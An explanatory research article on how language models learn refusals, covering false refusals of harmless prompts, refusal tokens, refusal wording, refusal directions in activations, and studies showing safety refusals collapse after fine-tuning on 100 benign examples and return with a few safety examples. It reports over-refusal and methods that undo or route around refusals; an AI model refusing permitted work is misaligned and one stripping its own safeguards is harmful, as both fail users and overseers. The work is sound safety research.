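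Developers can also take the answers from the model itself. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), the researchers sampled four responses to each harmless prompt that looked like a jailbreak and used one that wasn't a refusal as the training answer. The 8B model refused 17.5% of the time, so if its refusals were spread randomly across prompts, it would refuse all four times on only about 0.1% of them. The researchers actually lost 9% of the prompts because all four responses were refusals. The refusals must have been concentrated on certain prompts, and this method discards the prompts that most need an answered example.

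Remedies for over-refusal applied after training tend to make a model answer more unsafe prompts as well as more safe ones. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested three on Llama models, including rephrasing the prompt and telling the model to ignore a word that triggers refusals. All three increased answers to both safe and unsafe prompts, though the increase on unsafe prompts was moderate for Llama 3.1 8B.

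### Refusal tokens

In 2024, Jain and colleagues proposed a way to adjust how often a model refuses without retraining it. During SFT, they put a special refusal token before every refusal and a different token before every ordinary answer. The trained model begins each response by predicting one of these tokens. An operator who controls text generation can set a threshold and have the model refuse only when the probability of the refusal token exceeds it.

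Suppose the refusal token has a probability of 0.4 for the tax question and 0.1 for the Napoleon question. With a threshold of 0.3, the model refuses only the tax question, and with a threshold of 0.5, it answers both. If the Napoleon question had the higher probability, no threshold would make the model refuse the tax question and answer the Napoleon one. Adjusting the threshold changes how many questions the model refuses, but the model still has to learn from the training data which questions should get higher refusal probabilities.

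After training on about 10,000 refusals, Llama 3 8B wrongly refused 31.8% of harmless questions that resembled the refused ones. Adding a refusal token alone left the rate about the same, at 32.9%. Adding about 1,000 borderline questions with answers to the training data reduced it to 18.2%, and using the refusal token as well reduced it to 13.3%.

Using separate tokens for five categories of refusal lowered the false refusal rate to 11.6%. That is only about six fewer false refusals among 379 questions, so the main benefit of separate tokens is that developers can adjust each category independently. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 for two categories raised their refusal rates from about 85% to 90% and 94%, while false refusals stayed at about 12%. The same threshold on a single shared token raised false refusals to 22.8%. A developer could use a category token for mathematics in the same way,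 without changing safety refusals.

### When the instruction disappears

A model can also stop refusing on the trained topic if the prompt changes. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, the model that had learned to say "I don't know" stopped doing so when the prompt lacked the explicit instruction, even though half of its training prompts had lacked it too.

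This result is limited evidence about training on refusal pairs because the training method was different. The researchers describe the model as fine-tuned, but their paper describes no SFT stage. They went straight to reinforcement learning, which strengthens whichever of the model's own responses earn a high reward. For short questions, a correct answer earned 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0. If the model almost never said "I don't know" without the instruction, it would have had few such refusals to learn from. SFT supplies the refusal for every training prompt, so it can raise the probability of refusing whether or not an instruction is present.

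The mathematics models of Nikolić and colleagues support this distinction. They refused about 95% of word problems without being told to refuse, although the test prompts named the subject. The models of Yunis and colleagues provide no evidence either way, because their system prompt was present throughout. A developer who trains with such a prompt should keep it in place or test the model without it before relying on the refusal.

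## Why does the wording of the refusals matter?

Yunis and colleagues paired every prompt in their reject set with the same refusal sentence, while Nikolić and colleagues varied the wording to keep their models from becoming too rigid. Nikolić and colleagues say that varying the wording somewhat lowers the refusal rate before any attack and makes the refusals slightly easier to circumvent with jailbreaks. They report no comparison run that changes only the wording, but the way the loss is calculated gives reasons to expect varied wording to weaken refusals to some extent.

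### What variety does to the loss

Suppose every training question has the response "That's a request I'm not equipped to handle." The model can then bring the loss close to zero just by learning to give this one sentence a probability close to 1.

Now suppose the developer writes 20 phrasings and picks one at random for each question. Nothing in a question indicates which phrasing goes with it, so the model can't do better on average than to spread its probability evenly. If qᵢ is the probability of phrasing i, the average loss per response has a floor:

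$$-\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20}\ln q_i \;\ge\; \ln 20 \approx 3.0 \text{ nats}$$

The loss reaches the floor when every qᵢ is 1/20. If the model gave one phrasing a probability of 0.95 and shared the remaining 0.05 among the other 19, the average loss would be about 5.6 nats.

At the floor, the pushes on each token's score cancel out. If all 20 phrasings begin with different tokens, "That" gets an upward push of 0.95 from the one response in 20 that begins with it, and a downward push of 0.05 from each of the other 19, which adds up to 0.95. So a training loss stuck at 3 nats doesn't mean that the refusal training failed. The model may refuse as reliably as one with a loss of zero. The loss on the training examples can also fall below the floor if the model trains on them several times and memorises which phrasing goes with which question.

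Real phrasings tend to start with the same few words. If ten begin with "I", five with "Sorry" and the other five with a different word each, about 1.4 of the 3.0 nats come from the first token and the other 1.6 from later tokens.

Spreading the probability of refusing over many phrasings can change whether the model refuses. For example, a model might give refusals a total probability of 0.90 after the apple question and give "You", the opening of the ordinary answer, 0.10. If it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, it refuses 90% of the time, however many phrasings it has learned. But many tests use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. With one phrasing, "That" has a probability of 0.90 and the model always refuses. With 20 equally likely phrasings that all open differently, each opening has a probability of only 0.045, so greedy decoding picks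 "You" and the model answers.

This could produce both of the problems that Nikolić and colleagues describe, because an attack then has a much smaller lead to overcome. But the example is extreme. If half of the phrasings began with "I", that token would have a probability of 0.45 and the model would still refuse. Under random sampling, the number of phrasings makes no difference to the attacker, because getting an answer half the time requires raising the odds of answering ninefold either way.

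### Refusals without a refusal statement

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Minji Kim and Hyounghun Kim directly tested the effect of how refusals are worded. They fine-tuned four base models of 7 to 9 billion weights, from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families, on 1,024 ordinary Alpaca pairs and 256 safety pairs from the dataset of Bianchi and colleagues. The versions of the training data differed only in their safety responses.

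A larger Llama model first rewrote each safety response as a stock refusal statement followed by at least two sentences of rationale. It then produced versions that kept only the statement, kept only the rationale, or moved the statement to the middle or the end. Of two further versions, one named the requested action in the rationale ("Counterfeiting money is illegal") and the other replaced it with a generic phrase ("this kind of behavior").

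Two of the tests, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, consist of harmful requests. The other two, XSTest and OKTest, consist of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to blow up a balloon. The table gives the share of prompts that the Llama model answered. A good model would score low on the harmful tests and high on the harmless ones.

| Safety responses in training | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) |
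|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Statement in the middle | 58% | 52% | 3% | 3% |
| Statement at the end | 60% | 54% | 2% | 4% |
| Statement only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Generic rationale only | 66% | 60% | 3% | 2% |
| Request-specific rationale only | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

Removing the statement raised the XSTest score from 39% to 71% on one model and by 24 to 28 points on the other three. The Llama models trained with and without the statement both declined to explain how to blow up a house. The one trained on rationales alone explained how to blow up a balloon, while the one trained on statements and rationales apologised and offered advice on handling balloons safely.

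Safety declined only slightly. The share of harmful requests that Llama answered rose from 2% to 6% on MaliciousInstruct and stayed at 2% on AdvBench. Mistral had the largest increases, from 0% to 6% and from 1% to 4%. When Kim and Kim had GPT-5.1 grade the responses instead, the two kinds of training differed by at most three percentage points on any model, and neither was consistently safer. On four benchmarks that include jailbreak-style prompts, models trained on rationales alone answered about as many harmful requests as those trained on statements and rationales.

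Some of the gain may come from the training prompts. One asks what happens if you put a fork in a microwave. The original response declines to give instructions, then warns about sparks and fire. Removing the refusal statement leaves only the warning, which is a good answer to the question. If many of the 256 prompts are like this, removing the statement turned some refusal pairs into examples of answering questions near the boundary, and training on such examples reduces false refusals anyway.

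Kim and Kim ruled out two simpler explanations. Rationales are much longer than statements, so they cut each rationale to its first sentence, which brought the average length to 98 characters, against 89 for statements. Llama still answered 74% of the XSTest prompts. They also added "Let's think step by step." to the test prompts to see whether reasoning would help the models trained on statements, but it made little difference.

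The result held for models from 2 to 72 billion weights, and it didn't depend on fine-tuning. When the researchers put a few example conversations in the prompt instead, Llama answered 52% of the XSTest prompts if the examples included statements and rationales, and 81% if they included only rationales.

The effect on general ability is less clear. Kim and Kim call it negligible on standard benchmarks, and each model's averages stay within about two points of each other. But Qwen's GSM8K score was 82% after training on statements, 76% with statements and rationales, and 69% with rationales alone. Gemma's score rose from 58% with statements to 65% with rationales. Changes this large in opposite directions suggest that the scores vary a lot between training runs, so a developer should measure them for their own model.

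The most worrying result for topic refusals is that the Llama model trained only on statements answered 48% of the XSTest prompts with 256 safety examples, but only 16% with 2,048. The model trained on rationales stayed at about 70%. Nikolić and colleagues trained on several times as many refusals, and the example they give is a bare statement, so their mathematics models may wrongly refuse questions that only resemble mathematics.

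The two studies started from different kinds of model, though. Kim and Kim used base models, so almost everything their models learned about refusing came from a few hundred examples. Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 85% of the XSTest prompts but only 7% of the AdvBench prompts, a better balance than most of the versions in the table. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves. A chat model already well trained in what to refuse may also be less sensitive to wording.

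### Why the opening matters most

The position results suggest that the opening of the response matters. Moving the same statement from the beginning to the end raised the XSTest score on all four models, by 10 to 24 points. When the statement comes first, the model has to refuse before it has written anything about the request. A rationale usually begins with the requested action, so the model's first words depend much more on the request.

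Kim and Kim measured this commitment by the entropy of the first token, −Σ p ln p over the whole vocabulary, which is zero when one token has all the probability. On harmful prompts, the Llama model trained on statements and rationales averaged 0.04 nats, so its first token was nearly fixed. The model trained on rationales alone averaged 1.11 nats, equivalent to an even choice among three tokens. On ordinary prompts the two models were much closer, at 0.62 and 0.76 nats.

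The low entropy is consistent with the stock statements in that training set not being identical, because refusals can vary considerably and still have an almost uniform opening. For example, "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "I apologize" all begin with "I".

A fixed opening can lower a model's XSTest score even if it contains no refusal. When the researchers put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale, Llama's score fell from 71% to 44%, nearly as low as with a refusal statement. The phrase presumably became a signal for refusing because it appeared only in the safety responses. A useful control would be to put it in front of the ordinary answers too, so that it no longer distinguished them from the safety responses.

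They also tested which words in a prompt triggered the refusal. They blanked out one token at a time, measured how much the entropy of the first response token changed, and sorted the results for 79 XSTest prompts by hand. In the Llama model trained with statements, risky-looking words had the most influence in 48 prompts, and words that conveyed the actual request had the most in 7. In the model trained with rationales, words that conveyed the request had the most influence in 78.

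A further experiment tied the refusal to particular words. The researchers trained a separate model for each of five words: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". In each training set, only the responses to prompts with the chosen word (about 51 of the 256) began with a refusal statement, and the rest contained only a rationale. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions that Llama answered fell from 88% to 72%. In the other four models, the share was 88% or 90%.

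The evidence for "money" is weaker than it looks. Llama's score on harmless "money" questions fell from 60% to 36% when the statements were paired with that word, but it also fell to 42% in each of the other four models, a difference of only three questions out of 50. The results for all five words together still support the idea that SFT links a stock opening to superficial features of the preceding prompts.

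### Fifteen ways to refuse

If a uniform opening is the problem, varied openings should help. Kim and Kim replaced the stock refusal statements with 15 they wrote in different styles, including formal, concise and empathetic ones, and kept the rationales the same. Each table cell gives the share of harmless XSTest prompts answered, then the share of harmful AdvBench prompts answered.

| Model | Stock statements | Fifteen statements | No statement |
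|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% / 2% | 55% / 2% | 71% / 2% |
| Mistral 7B | 49% / 1% | 63% / 10% | 75% / 4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44% / 1% | 44% / 6% | 68% / 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% / 2% | 43% / 4% | 65% / 3% |

Varying the refusal statement clearly helped Llama, which answered more harmless questions without becoming less safe. Mistral also answered more harmless questions, but it answered ten times as many harmful ones. Gemma answered more harmful requests without answering more of the harmless questions in XSTest. Every model answered more harmless questions when the statement was removed than when it was varied, and none answered more of AdvBench's harmful requests with no statement than with 15.

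These figures give some support to Nikolić and colleagues. Refusals became less rigid on three of the four models, if rigidity means refusing harmless questions, and three of the four refused harmful requests less often. But the AdvBench requests are direct, so the experiment doesn't show whether varied refusals make jailbreaks easier. The experiment also compared 15 phrasings with stock refusals that already varied somewhat, so a comparison with a single sentence might show a larger effect.

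Kim and Kim used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, in all their tests, and this may explain part of the result. Splitting the probability of a refusal among 15 statements could make the first token of an answer the most probable one, which would increase answers to both harmful and harmless prompts. However, the models trained on rationales also had widely spread openings and still refused nearly all harmful requests. Repeating the test with random sampling would show how much of the effect depends on decoding.

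Fixed wording also has a drawback. In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the few fixed openings used in most refusals are a weakness in models' safety training. So a developer who wants robust refusals can't simply go back to one sentence, but the Mistral result is a reason to test varied refusals on harmful requests before relying on them.

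### Counting refusals that vary

Refusals are harder to count when their wording varies. The quickest way to measure a refusal rate is to search responses for stock phrases, as Yunis and colleagues did with words like "cannot" and "sorry". This works well when the training data contain a single refusal sentence. But a search for those two words would miss "That's not something I can provide guidance on", one of the 15 statements that Kim and Kim wrote.

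If a search recognises 15 of 20 equally common phrasings, a model that refuses every question appears to refuse only 75% of them. Varied wording would then seem to have weakened the refusal, when in fact the search had missed a quarter of the refusals. Adding all 20 phrasings to the search would help, but a fine-tuned model can blend them or produce new ones. A longer list of phrases also miscounts more ordinary answers as refusals, such as one that begins with "I'm sorry to hear that" and goes on to help.

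Nikolić and colleagues avoided this problem by checking for an answer in the required format. This works however the model words its refusal, but only for questions with short, standard answers, which most requests don't have.

For open-ended requests, researchers usually have another language model judge the responses. For a safety experiment in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026), Kang, Dabas and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score each response from 0 to 1 and counted scores of 0 as explicit refusals. A judge model can recognize refusals worded in new ways, but the count then depends on the judge's instructions.

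Kim and Kim measured how much the proportion of responses counted as real answers depends on the grader. People and automatic judges graded the responses of the Llama model trained on rationales to 550 harmless prompts from XSTest and OKTest. People counted 74% of the XSTest responses and 58% of the OKTest responses as real answers. A Llama judge instructed to treat any disclaimer as a refusal came close, at 71% and 60%. The same judge with looser instructions gave 81% and 75%, and WildGuard, a classifier that many researchers use for this purpose, gave 79% and 68%.

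On OKTest, the looser instructions raised the score by 15 points without any change in the model. Llama gained about as much on that test (14 points) from the 15 varied statements. Refusal rates from studies with different judges are therefore hard to compare, especially when the refusals differ in style. The human grades are also limited, because five students each graded a different set of responses, so there is no measure of how often people agree.

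### Varied phrasing and varied reasons

The same refusal can be phrased in different ways, such as "I can't help with sums" or "Sums are something I have to leave to others." The reason given can also vary. For the tax question, the assistant could explain that working out what someone owes takes a calculation, and that it doesn't do calculations. For the baker's question, it could explain that finding the number of rolls means multiplying.

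Varying the phrasing of refusals affects the loss differently from varying the reasons they give. A phrasing picked at random is unrelated to the question, so about 3.0 nats of loss remain however well the model interprets the question. Reasons depend on the question. If each of 20 reasons fits a different kind of question, the loss can fall to zero, but only if the model distinguishes the 20 kinds. Training on reasons, unlike training on random phrasings, therefore rewards attention to the question's content.

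The results for specific reasons fit this account. When the reasons named the requested action, all four models answered more of the harmless XSTest prompts than they did with generic reasons, by 12 to 14 points. They also answered more of the harmful MaliciousInstruct prompts, by one to five points. Varied phrasing had a less consistent benefit, ranging from zero to 16 points on the same harmless prompts.

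This is evidence that specific reasons help, though, not necessarily that varied ones do. A rationale that names the requested action differs from prompt to prompt, so the specific rationales were also more varied than the generic ones. Shuffling the specific rationales among the prompts could separate the two effects, because the training set would keep the same variety but the reasons would no longer fit the requests. If the benefit disappeared, it must have come from the fit.

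All of these experiments concern harmful requests, so applying them to a mathematics refusal takes some guesswork. A reason such as "this takes a calculation" states what the tax question and the baker's question have in common and the Napoleon question lacks, so it might help the model learn to refuse only the questions the developer intends. The developer would have to check that the reasons don't give away part of the answer, as the microwave rationale does. For example, a refusal that explains which two numbers to multiply gives away most of the solution to a school word problem.

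## What changes inside the model?

A model that refuses mathematics after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may have lost the ability to do arithmetic, or it may still have the ability and not use it. The refusal rate can't distinguish these cases, because the model refuses in both. LoRA leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged, but the ability could still be lost. The model computes with W₀ + BA, and the learned update BA could cancel whatever W₀ contributes to arithmetic.

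Researchers compare the numbers inside a model before and after training. Most of their evidence suggests that refusal training changes when a model expresses its knowledge but leaves much of that knowledge in place. Nearly all of this evidence comes from refusals of harmful requests, so applying it to a model trained to refuse mathematics is an inference.

### Activations, layers and directions

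While a model processes a prompt, it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activations. In Llama 3 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers, and the model updates it in 32 steps called layers. Each layer adds the outputs of two components to the list. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's list separately. If x is the list for one token at the start of a layer, then

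$$x' = x + \text{Attn}(x, \text{earlier tokens}) \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x' + \text{MLP}(x')$$

After the last layer, the model converts the list of 4,096 numbers at the prompt's final token into a score for each possible first token of the response. Anything that makes the model refuse the baker's question therefore has to affect those numbers or the conversion.

A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, so a change in the list has a direction. Researchers usually find a refusal direction by averaging the activations over prompts that the model refuses and subtracting the average over prompts that it answers:

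$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{refused}} - \bar{x}_{\text{answered}}$$

If each token had only two activation values, group averages of (5, 1) and (2, 1) would differ by r = (3, 0), so only the first value would separate the groups. Researchers then add a multiple of r to the activations as the model runs, a form of activation steering. If the model refuses more often, r influences refusal rather than being merely a side effect of it.

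### One refusal direction or several?

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) found that, in each of 13 open chat models, one direction in the model's activations accounted for much of the refusal. Adding this direction to Gemma 7B's activations made the model decline to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

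That work covered only harmful requests. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. These included refusals of requests involving crime or hate speech, requests with missing information, requests beyond the model's abilities, and questions that treat the model as a person, such as "Why did you hit me?" In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. When the team recomputed a direction from different prompts of the same kind, the cosine between versions averaged at least 0.95, so the differences between kinds aren't sampling noise.

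A cosine of 0.5 between two refusal directions is weak evidence that the refusals have anything in common. The team computed ten of the 11 directions by subtracting an average over the same pool of harmless prompts. If three groups of prompts are equally far apart, the directions from one group to the other two are 60 degrees apart, which is a cosine of exactly 0.5. Two unrelated kinds of refusal could give this result just because both differ from the same harmless prompts.

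Steering gives better evidence that the directions share a part. Joad and colleagues steered Gemma along each direction in turn and tested it on 200 prompts, half of them harmless. At full strength, whichever direction they used, the model refused at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones. They conclude that the directions work like a single control knob. The similarity is partly a ceiling effect. At lower strength, the model refused between 38% and 82% of the harmless prompts depending on the direction, so some directions are more potent than others. But they all increased refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together.

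The directions differed more in the style of refusal they produced. Steering along the direction for questions that treat the model as a person made Gemma cite its own limitations in all 25 test replies. The direction for incomplete requests mostly produced complaints that the request was unclear, and the crime direction mostly produced warnings about harm. The pattern was weaker in Llama 3 8B, where the first of these directions most often produced a safety warning.

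To look for features shared by the different kinds of refusal, the team used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations down into a few active features from a large dictionary. For each kind of refusal, they listed the 1,000 features (of 16,384) whose activity differed most between refused and answered prompts. Depending on the layer, 878 to 893 features, about 5% of the dictionary, appeared in all 11 lists. This probably overstates the overlap, because only a small share of features is active at any one time, so a list of 1,000 may be padded with features that hardly distinguish refusals from answers. Still, steering with just the top ten features for each kind also increased refusals, while randomly chosen features had a much weaker effect.

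### Where SFT changes the activations

Yunis and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence for topic refusals, because their models refused harmless tasks such as summarisation. They ran the same prompts through a 7B Mistral model before and after training and measured how much the direction of each token's activations changed at each layer. SFT and direct preference optimization (DPO) changed the activations only near the end of the prompt, while Circuit Breakers changed them throughout. For types of task absent from the training data, SFT made only small changes, near the end of the prompt and in the deeper layers.

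One would expect this from the training losses. The SFT loss covers only response tokens, and the model predicts the first of them from the activations at the last prompt token, so changing those activations is the most direct way to make a refusal probable. Activations at earlier tokens matter only if attention carries their information forward. The Circuit Breakers loss instead applies directly to the activations, so it acts on them across the whole prompt.

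Yunis and colleagues suggest that this is why Circuit Breakers resists disguised prompts better. SFT leaves most of the model's processing unchanged, so a prompt that alters the final steps can get around the refusal.

The result also suggests that a model trained by SFT to refuse mathematics still processes the baker's question much as it did before, including the trays, the rolls and the quantity asked for, and that its processing diverges only after that. However, this doesn't show that the model can still solve the problem. A chat model does most of its arithmetic while writing out the steps, and a refusing model doesn't write them. The measurement covers only the activations for the prompt, so it would miss damage to the later calculation. The size of a change in the activations also doesn't indicate its importance, since a small change in the right direction can be enough to switch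 the model between answering and refusing.

### When 100 ordinary examples break a refusal

If refusal training had erased a model's harmful knowledge, later training on harmless questions couldn't restore it. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave some copies of the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B extra refusal training, on either 256 or about 10,000 examples. They then fine-tuned every copy on 100 ordinary examples from Alpaca, with no harmful content and no refusals. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, as judged by GPT-4o mini, and scores on the MMLU exam.

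| Model | Extra refusal examples | Unsafe answers, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 6.2% → 75.4% | 68.6% → 55.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 256 | 0% → 85.7% | 66.5% → 52.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 10,000 | 0% → 59.6% | 63.1% → 47.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | none | 7.3% → 63.6% | 74.3% → 69.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 256 | 0% → 72.4% | 74.0% → 70.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | about 10,000 | 0% → 67.5% | 73.7% → 68.7% |

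A hundred harmless examples can't teach a model how to answer harmful requests, so the content of the unsafe answers must have come from what the models already knew. The refusal training had therefore suppressed that knowledge without erasing it. However, the judge checked only whether the answers were unsafe, not whether they were correct, so some of the knowledge could have been damaged. Damage is easier to check for in mathematics, because researchers can mark the answers that counter fine-tuning recovers.

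Guo and colleagues stress that safety collapsed while general ability declined much less. The difference is clearest for Qwen, which lost three to five points on MMLU. The Llama model that reached 85.7% lost 14 points, about a third of its margin over random guessing, so its training also substantially damaged its general ability.

A common explanation for such losses is that a few of the ordinary examples push the weights directly against refusal. The team tested this by fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with refusal. By one selection method, unsafe answers in the Llama model with 256 extra refusal examples rose to 54%, compared with 83% for a random 100. Conflict between examples therefore worsens the loss but isn't necessary for it.

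The type of fine-tuning mattered more. With LoRA, the same Llama model gave 24.5% unsafe answers after 100 examples, with no loss in its MMLU score, and 58.8% after 5,000. ASAM, a method that favours weights where small changes matter less, helped the corresponding Qwen model considerably (18.7% unsafe after 100 examples) but the Llama model only slightly (77.6%).

### Sharpness in the last layer

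Guo and colleagues attribute the collapse of refusal to a failure of routing. They argue that refusal training teaches a model to connect its recognition of a harmful request to a refusal through a few late components, and that ordinary fine-tuning disrupts this connection but leaves the recognition intact.

Their first evidence is a measure of how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. For each of 100 harmful prompts, they took a refusal as the target response and computed how steeply its log-probability rises or falls with each weight in one part of the network. This gives a list of slopes, g. A small change to the weights in direction v then changes the log-probability in proportion to g · v. The sharpness A is the average of (g · v)² in whichever direction v makes that average largest:

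$$A = \max_{\lVert v \rVert = 1} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (g_i \cdot v)^2$$

A is also the largest eigenvalue of the empirical Fisher matrix. A high value means that a small weight change in at least one direction has a large effect on refusals. Before the extra refusal training, one direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity, compared with 27% for answers to SciQ, a set of school science questions. A harmful change therefore only has to move the weights along a few directions.

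The extra refusal training cut sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. After the 100 Alpaca examples, sharpness fell further in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in the last layer's MLP output matrix. In a separate model trained to answer SciQ questions and then given the same kind of Alpaca training, last-layer sharpness for correct answers rose only 1.2-fold. Because sharpness is based on squared slopes, the slopes became about 3.3 times as steep for refusals and 1.1 times as steep for science answers. The Llama model's SciQ accuracy still fell from 90.9% to 77.4%.

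Sharpness may have risen partly because the model stopped refusing. The loss has a steeper slope for an improbable target token than for a probable one. If the probability of a refusal's opening token drops from 0.95 to 0.02, the square of that slope rises nearly 400-fold. Any training that makes refusals improbable should therefore tend to increase their measured sharpness, whatever the mechanism. The SciQ model still gave mostly correct answers, so its slopes should have grown less. This can't be the whole explanation, because steeper slopes at the output should also raise sharpness in the middle layers, where it fell. The concentration of the increase in the last layer is therefore better evidence for the routing account than the 11.2-fold figure.

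### Does the refusal signal survive?

Sharpness describes the weights, so the team also looked at what the model computes when it reads a harmful prompt. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion step to the activations after an earlier layer, producing scores that show which tokens those activations already favour. At each layer, they calculated a margin, which is the highest score among a set of refusal tokens minus the highest score among a set of tokens that begin an answer. For example, if the highest-scoring refusal token is "Sorry" at 12 and the highest-scoring answer token is "Sure" at 9, the margin is 3, and the activations favour refusal.

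In the Llama model trained on about 10,000 extra refusal examples, the margin (refusal score minus answering score) became positive near the output. After the Alpaca training, the model still produced a signal to refuse, with refusal scores rising through the middle and late layers. But the answering scores rose earlier and went higher, so the margin stayed negative.

The logit lens only shows what accompanies a refusal. To test causes, the team used activation patching. They ran the same harmful prompt through the model before and after the Alpaca training and copied the activations at the last prompt position, after one layer, from the earlier model into the later one. The later model then finished its computation from there. The effect of the patch is the share of the difference between the two models that it transfers:

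$$\text{Effect} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{after}}}{m_{\text{before}} - m_{\text{after}}}$$

where m is the margin at the output. For example, if the margin is 6 before the Alpaca training and −4 after it, a patch that brings it up to 1 has an effect of 0.5.

Patching after the final layer restored 96.9% of the margin, and the reverse patch made the refusing model favour an answer. Guo and colleagues conclude that computation in the final layer is the main cause of the change, but this patch would restore nearly the whole margin wherever in the network the damage had occurred. It replaces almost everything the model uses to choose its first token, leaving only a rescaling and the conversion to token scores. Patches in earlier layers are more informative. The effect of patching grew with depth and was largest at the final layer, which suggests that the choice isn't settled at that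 position until the later layers. Since the team patched only one position, later layers could still use unpatched activations from the rest of the prompt.

### Getting the refusal back

Refusals also returned with very little training. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, ten safety examples reduced unsafe answers to 0% in both Llama and Qwen. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 were enough. Ten examples could hardly have covered the many kinds of harm in the test, so it is more likely that the models could still recognise harmful requests and only had to relearn to refuse them. However, the team mainly checked the recovered models on general benchmarks, and a model that refused too many harmless questions would also have scored 0%. Testing the models on the harmless questions in XSTest would show whether this happened.

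Starting the response with "I'm sorry" also reduced unsafe answers, without any change to the weights. They fell from 85.7% to 34.85% in the Llama model with 256 extra refusal examples, and from 59.6% to 2.12% in the Llama model with about 10,000. Guo and colleagues see this as further evidence that the models still recognise harmful requests. It is weaker evidence than the recovery from ten examples, because a response that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal whatever the question. Starting responses to harmless questions the same way would show how much of the effect depends on recognising harm.

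### Is a mathematics refusal like a safety refusal?

A mathematics refusal differs from both safety refusals, which models give when answering could do harm, and knowledge refusals, which they give when they don't know the answer. A model trained to refuse the baker's question could answer it without doing harm. Son and colleagues compared safety and knowledge refusals in the same models, and their results give some idea of where a topic refusal might fit.

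Researchers built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In one set, two prompts ask for phone numbers that the model should refuse to find. One is the number of a character in a novel, which doesn't exist, and the other is the number of a woman in the user's apartment building, which is private. The other two prompts ask for the numbers of the Library of Congress and the building's management office, which the model can help with. Each kind of refusal has its own controls, which makes the comparison fairer than subtracting the same pool of harmless prompts for both. In six models, the cosine between the directions for the two kinds of refusal peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, in the early to middle layers. The parts specific to each kind became distinct mainly in the last few layers.

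A probe trained to separate safety refusals from their controls also separated knowledge refusals from theirs with 80% to 86% accuracy. A probe trained on knowledge refusals did worse on safety refusals, with 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues propose that a mechanism common to both kinds first triggers a refusal, and the model then specifies the grounds. The direction common to both kinds raised the scores of words such as "sorry", while the difference between the two kinds' directions separated words such as "illegal" and "privacy" from words such as "presently".

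If this account is right, a mathematics refusal probably uses the same early commitment, which would fit how little training Nikolić and colleagues' mathematics models needed. The later stage is harder to predict. The wording "That's a request I'm not equipped to handle" resembles a refusal based on ability, and Joad and colleagues found that the directions for such refusals grouped separately from those for safety refusals. This reasoning is plausible, but neither study included a model trained to refuse a harmless subject it had mastered.

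The order in which Son and colleagues trained the two kinds of refusal also gives a clue about lost knowledge. These are their results for Llama 3 8B:

| Refusal training | GSM8K accuracy | MMLU accuracy | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 65.5% | 62.9% | 26.4% |
| Knowledge only | 42.3% | 65.5% | 59.6% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 66.6% | 61.8% | 15.2% |
| Safety only | 50.3% | 57.4% | 12.4% |
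| Safety, then knowledge | 35.3% | 46.6% | 74.8% |

Training on knowledge refusals lowered the model's score on the GSM8K word problems by 23 points, and the safety training that followed fully restored it. Qwen lost 25 points and then gained 33, while Gemma's score changed little. The safety data came from FalseReject, which mainly teaches a model to answer harmless prompts that look harmful. Unless the training mixture also contained many word problems, most of the lost arithmetic ability must have been suppressed rather than erased. The paper doesn't draw this conclusion, and it doesn't report how many of the missing answers were refusals and how many were mistakes.

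Training safety refusals first had a much worse outcome. Training a model to refuse mathematics is closer to this order, because Meta had already given Llama 3.1 its safety training. Yet the mathematics-refusing model of Nikolić and colleagues did no worse on humanities questions than before. The effect of order may therefore depend on whether the second round teaches a rule that affects every subject, such as refusing whenever an answer is uncertain, or a narrower one, such as refusing mathematics.

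A direct test would run the same word problems through the original model and the refusing one, then take the difference between their average activations. The cosine between that difference and the safety direction would show how much the two refusals have in common. The published weights of the mathematics models make this measurement possible. Subtracting the average activations for questions about Napoleon from those for word problems would be a worse test, because it would mix the refusal with the difference between history and arithmetic, which existed before any refusal training.

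## How does fine-tuning on correct answers undo the refusal?

Getting a refusing model to answer again and marking its answers tests whether it can still do the arithmetic. This is simpler than comparing activations, which can show how the refusal works but not whether the model has kept the ability. Nikolić and colleagues ran this test using counter fine-tuning, which trains the model on questions from the refused topic with correct answers. They applied it to the 8B and 70B Llama models but not to the 405B model.

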